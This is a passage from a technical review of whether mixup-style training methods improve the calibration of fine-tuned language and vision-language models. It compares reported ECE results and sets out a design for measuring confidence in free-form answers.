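For example, suppose a model is 95% confident on half of its questions and 55% confident on the other half. Reducing the spread by 7% changes these figures to 93.6% and 56.4%. If the model's accuracy on the two halves is 95% and 55%, it was perfectly calibrated before, and its ECE rises from 0 to 1.4%. If its accuracy is 85% and 65%, the same change lowers ECE from 10% to 8.6%.

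The scores also measure how likely the model finds a response that someone else wrote, not how likely that response is to be right. A good answer can be unlikely because there are many other good answers. Xiao and colleagues found that 56% of the 50 training examples with the lowest confidence were creative tasks, such as naming a website, and the rest were noisy or unanswered instructions. The 50 most confident examples were mainly grammar corrections. A model with calibrated token probabilities should be much less certain of the next word in a website name than in a corrected sentence, so some of the spread in confidence is justified.

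Neither the main experiments nor the appendices measure calibration. The appendices cover the choice of α and the loss weight, the human comparisons, scores by type of question, and training in Chinese and French.

### MergeMix and the calibration of image questions

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) measured ECE for a generative model in *MergeMix*, though they mixed only images. They trained LLaVA-v1.5-7B, which answers questions about pictures. MergeMix uses the model's attention scores to choose which patches of one picture to keep, and fills the rest with patches from another. The question and the correct answer stay the same.

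In this part of their work, no label is softened. A ranking loss instead trains the model to give the correct answer a higher probability with the original picture than with the mixed one:

−log σ[(β/|y|) log p(y | original) − (β/|y|) log p(y | mixed) − (1 − λ)]

Here y is the correct answer, |y| its length in tokens, β a fixed weight, λ the original picture's share of the mixture, and σ the function 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The required difference grows as λ decreases. The pseudocode subtracts λ instead of 1 − λ, which would reverse this, so anyone who reuses the method should check the code.

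The ranking loss can raise confidence as well as lower it. Suppose β = 1, and the model gives a one-token answer a probability of 80% with the original picture and 50% with a mixture that is 70% original. The loss is 0.61. Raising the first probability to 90% lowers the loss to 0.56, and so does reducing the second to 44%. Ordinary mixup instead penalizes very high confidence on the mixture.

The table shows ECE on four sets of short-answer questions. "Ordinary training" uses neither mixing nor a ranking loss, and the other rows use both. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one picture into another. The last column gives the error rate on SEED, calculated from the accuracy Jin and colleagues report.

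| Training method | GQA | POPE | ScienceQA | SEED | SEED error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 8.52% | 12.82% | 21.66% | 32.67% | 32.68% |
| Mixup | 6.09% | 12.72% | 21.51% | 33.26% | 33.27% |
| CutMix | 6.74% | 12.62% | 24.71% | 32.77% | 32.78% |
| MergeMix | 6.50% | 12.91% | 23.66% | 32.52% | 32.53% |

MergeMix lowered ECE by two points on GQA, raised it by two on ScienceQA and made little difference on the other two benchmarks. Ordinary image mixup did better than MergeMix on three of the four. Jin and colleagues repeated the experiment, passing only half and then a quarter of the image data to the language model. MergeMix still had lower ECE than ordinary training on GQA, but on ScienceQA it did worse with half the data and better with a quarter.

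On SEED, the ECE is almost exactly the error rate in every row, which happens when a model is nearly 100% confident in every answer, right or wrong. The small differences in ECE reflect accuracy alone, and none of the methods made the model noticeably less confident. Jin and colleagues don't explain how they calculated confidence, so it is unclear whether the high confidence comes from the model or the calculation.

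The experiment also can't separate the effect of mixing from that of the ranking loss, because no row has one without the other. A comparison of ranking losses elsewhere in the paper measures only accuracy. The GQA result therefore shows that the combination can help on one kind of question, but not that mixing lowers overconfidence in generated answers.

### LM-mixup writes new text

In *LM-mixup*, a language model reads several weak training examples on the same topic and writes one better example that combines their content, without averaging vectors or labels. *LM-mixup* first trains this model, a small Qwen model, on pairs of weak and good examples, then uses reinforcement learning to reward it for quality, for staying close in meaning to a reference text and for following the required format.

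Llama-3.1-8B averaged 61.5 on five benchmarks after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, half of them original high-quality examples and half written by LM-mixup. It averaged 57.9 when the second half consisted of unmodified low-quality examples, and 57.7 when it was fine-tuned on all 300,000 available examples.

But the new examples have ordinary one-hot labels at every position, rather than the soft labels that lower a classifier's confidence, so there is no particular reason to expect better calibration. The main experiments don't measure it. Kong and colleagues' inversedMixup does average vectors, but it is meant for training classifiers.

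### Mixup with low-rank fine-tuning

SFTMix works with LoRA, which many practitioners use to fine-tune large models by training only a small set of additional weights. On MT-Bench, Llama-3.1-8B scored 4.35 with LoRA alone and 4.57 with LoRA and SFTMix. Xiao and colleagues don't report ECE for this experiment either.

A small search of work from 2025 and 2026 found one study that combines mixup with LoRA and measures ECE. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B-Base on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Their baselines include mixup and Wang and colleagues' remedy, which recovers the original outputs from two mixtures. They conclude that their method calibrates better than existing ones.

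That method saves an early version of the model, chosen on held-out data, and adds two terms to the ordinary loss instead of mixing examples. One term keeps the model's predictions close to those of the early version. The other keeps them close to predictions based on how similar each example's feature vector in the early model is to the average vector of each class. This softens the target more for examples on which the early model was uncertain, whereas the softness of a mixup label depends on a random λ.

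The study tests how mixup affects calibration in larger and newer models than BERT, but it doesn't test free-form answers. Its multiple-choice questions are close to classification because the model only has to choose an option. Temperature scaling isn't among the listed baselines, although it remains a strong competitor. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) found that temperature scaling had the best ECE on most fine-tuned language models when the test data came from the same source as the training data. On data from another source, temperature scaling raised Llama's ECE from 17.8% to 25.1%.

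Other recent work on calibrating LoRA has mostly taken a Bayesian approach, which treats the added weights as uncertain instead of giving each a single value. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 84% lower ECE on models with 7 to 30 billion parameters, using about 1.2 times the training resources of ordinary LoRA. The uncertainty-aware baselines in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) include dropout, ensembles and several Bayesian versions of LoRA, but not mixup.

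The search found no reported ECE for SFTMix and no study that measured the calibration of free-form text answers after mixup. It also found no calibration results for mixup on generative models with more than 8 billion parameters, or on models that reason at length before answering. It is therefore unknown whether mixup would improve the calibration of the strongest models of 2026.

### Which confidence to measure

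Before testing mixup on written answers, researchers have to define what the confidence refers to. A classifier gives the same prediction every time, but a generative model that samples its tokens may answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Yang and colleagues use the term "response calibration" for the match between confidence and the correctness of a single answer. "Capability calibration" is the match between confidence and the share of all sampled answers to a question that would be correct.

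Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 70 of 100 attempts and reports 70% confidence every time. Its capability error is zero. But each single answer is either right or wrong, so the average squared error is

0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.21

Yang and colleagues prove that the capability error equals the average response error minus the variance of correctness between attempts, provided the confidence is the same for every attempt.

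Whether to use response calibration or capability calibration depends on how the confidence will be used. A doctor deciding whether to trust one written answer needs response calibration, while a system that decides whether to send a question to a stronger model before answering it needs capability calibration. The distinction matters most when a model gets several attempts. Yang and colleagues tried to predict whether Qwen3-8B would solve a mathematics problem at least once in 64 attempts. Predictions based on whether a single answer was correct had a mean squared error of 0.154, compared with 0.013 for their trained probe.

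*Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) is a good template for the experiment, though it doesn't focus on mixup. It measures ECE after both LoRA and full fine-tuning, on multiple-choice and open-ended questions, and fits the temperature only on data from the original source. The experiment could add SFTMix, label smoothing, and a version of SFTMix with random pairs to this design.

For multiple-choice questions, the natural measure of confidence is the probability of the chosen option, since mixup acts directly on token probabilities. For open-ended questions, the test should sample several answers, group them by meaning and estimate the answer probability from those groups. It should report the model's stated percentages separately. Each measure must be computed the same way for every model, because a change of method could easily hide any effect of mixup. For Qwen3-8B on SimpleQA, switching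 from a stated percentage to a probe changed the error from 0.467 to 0.031.
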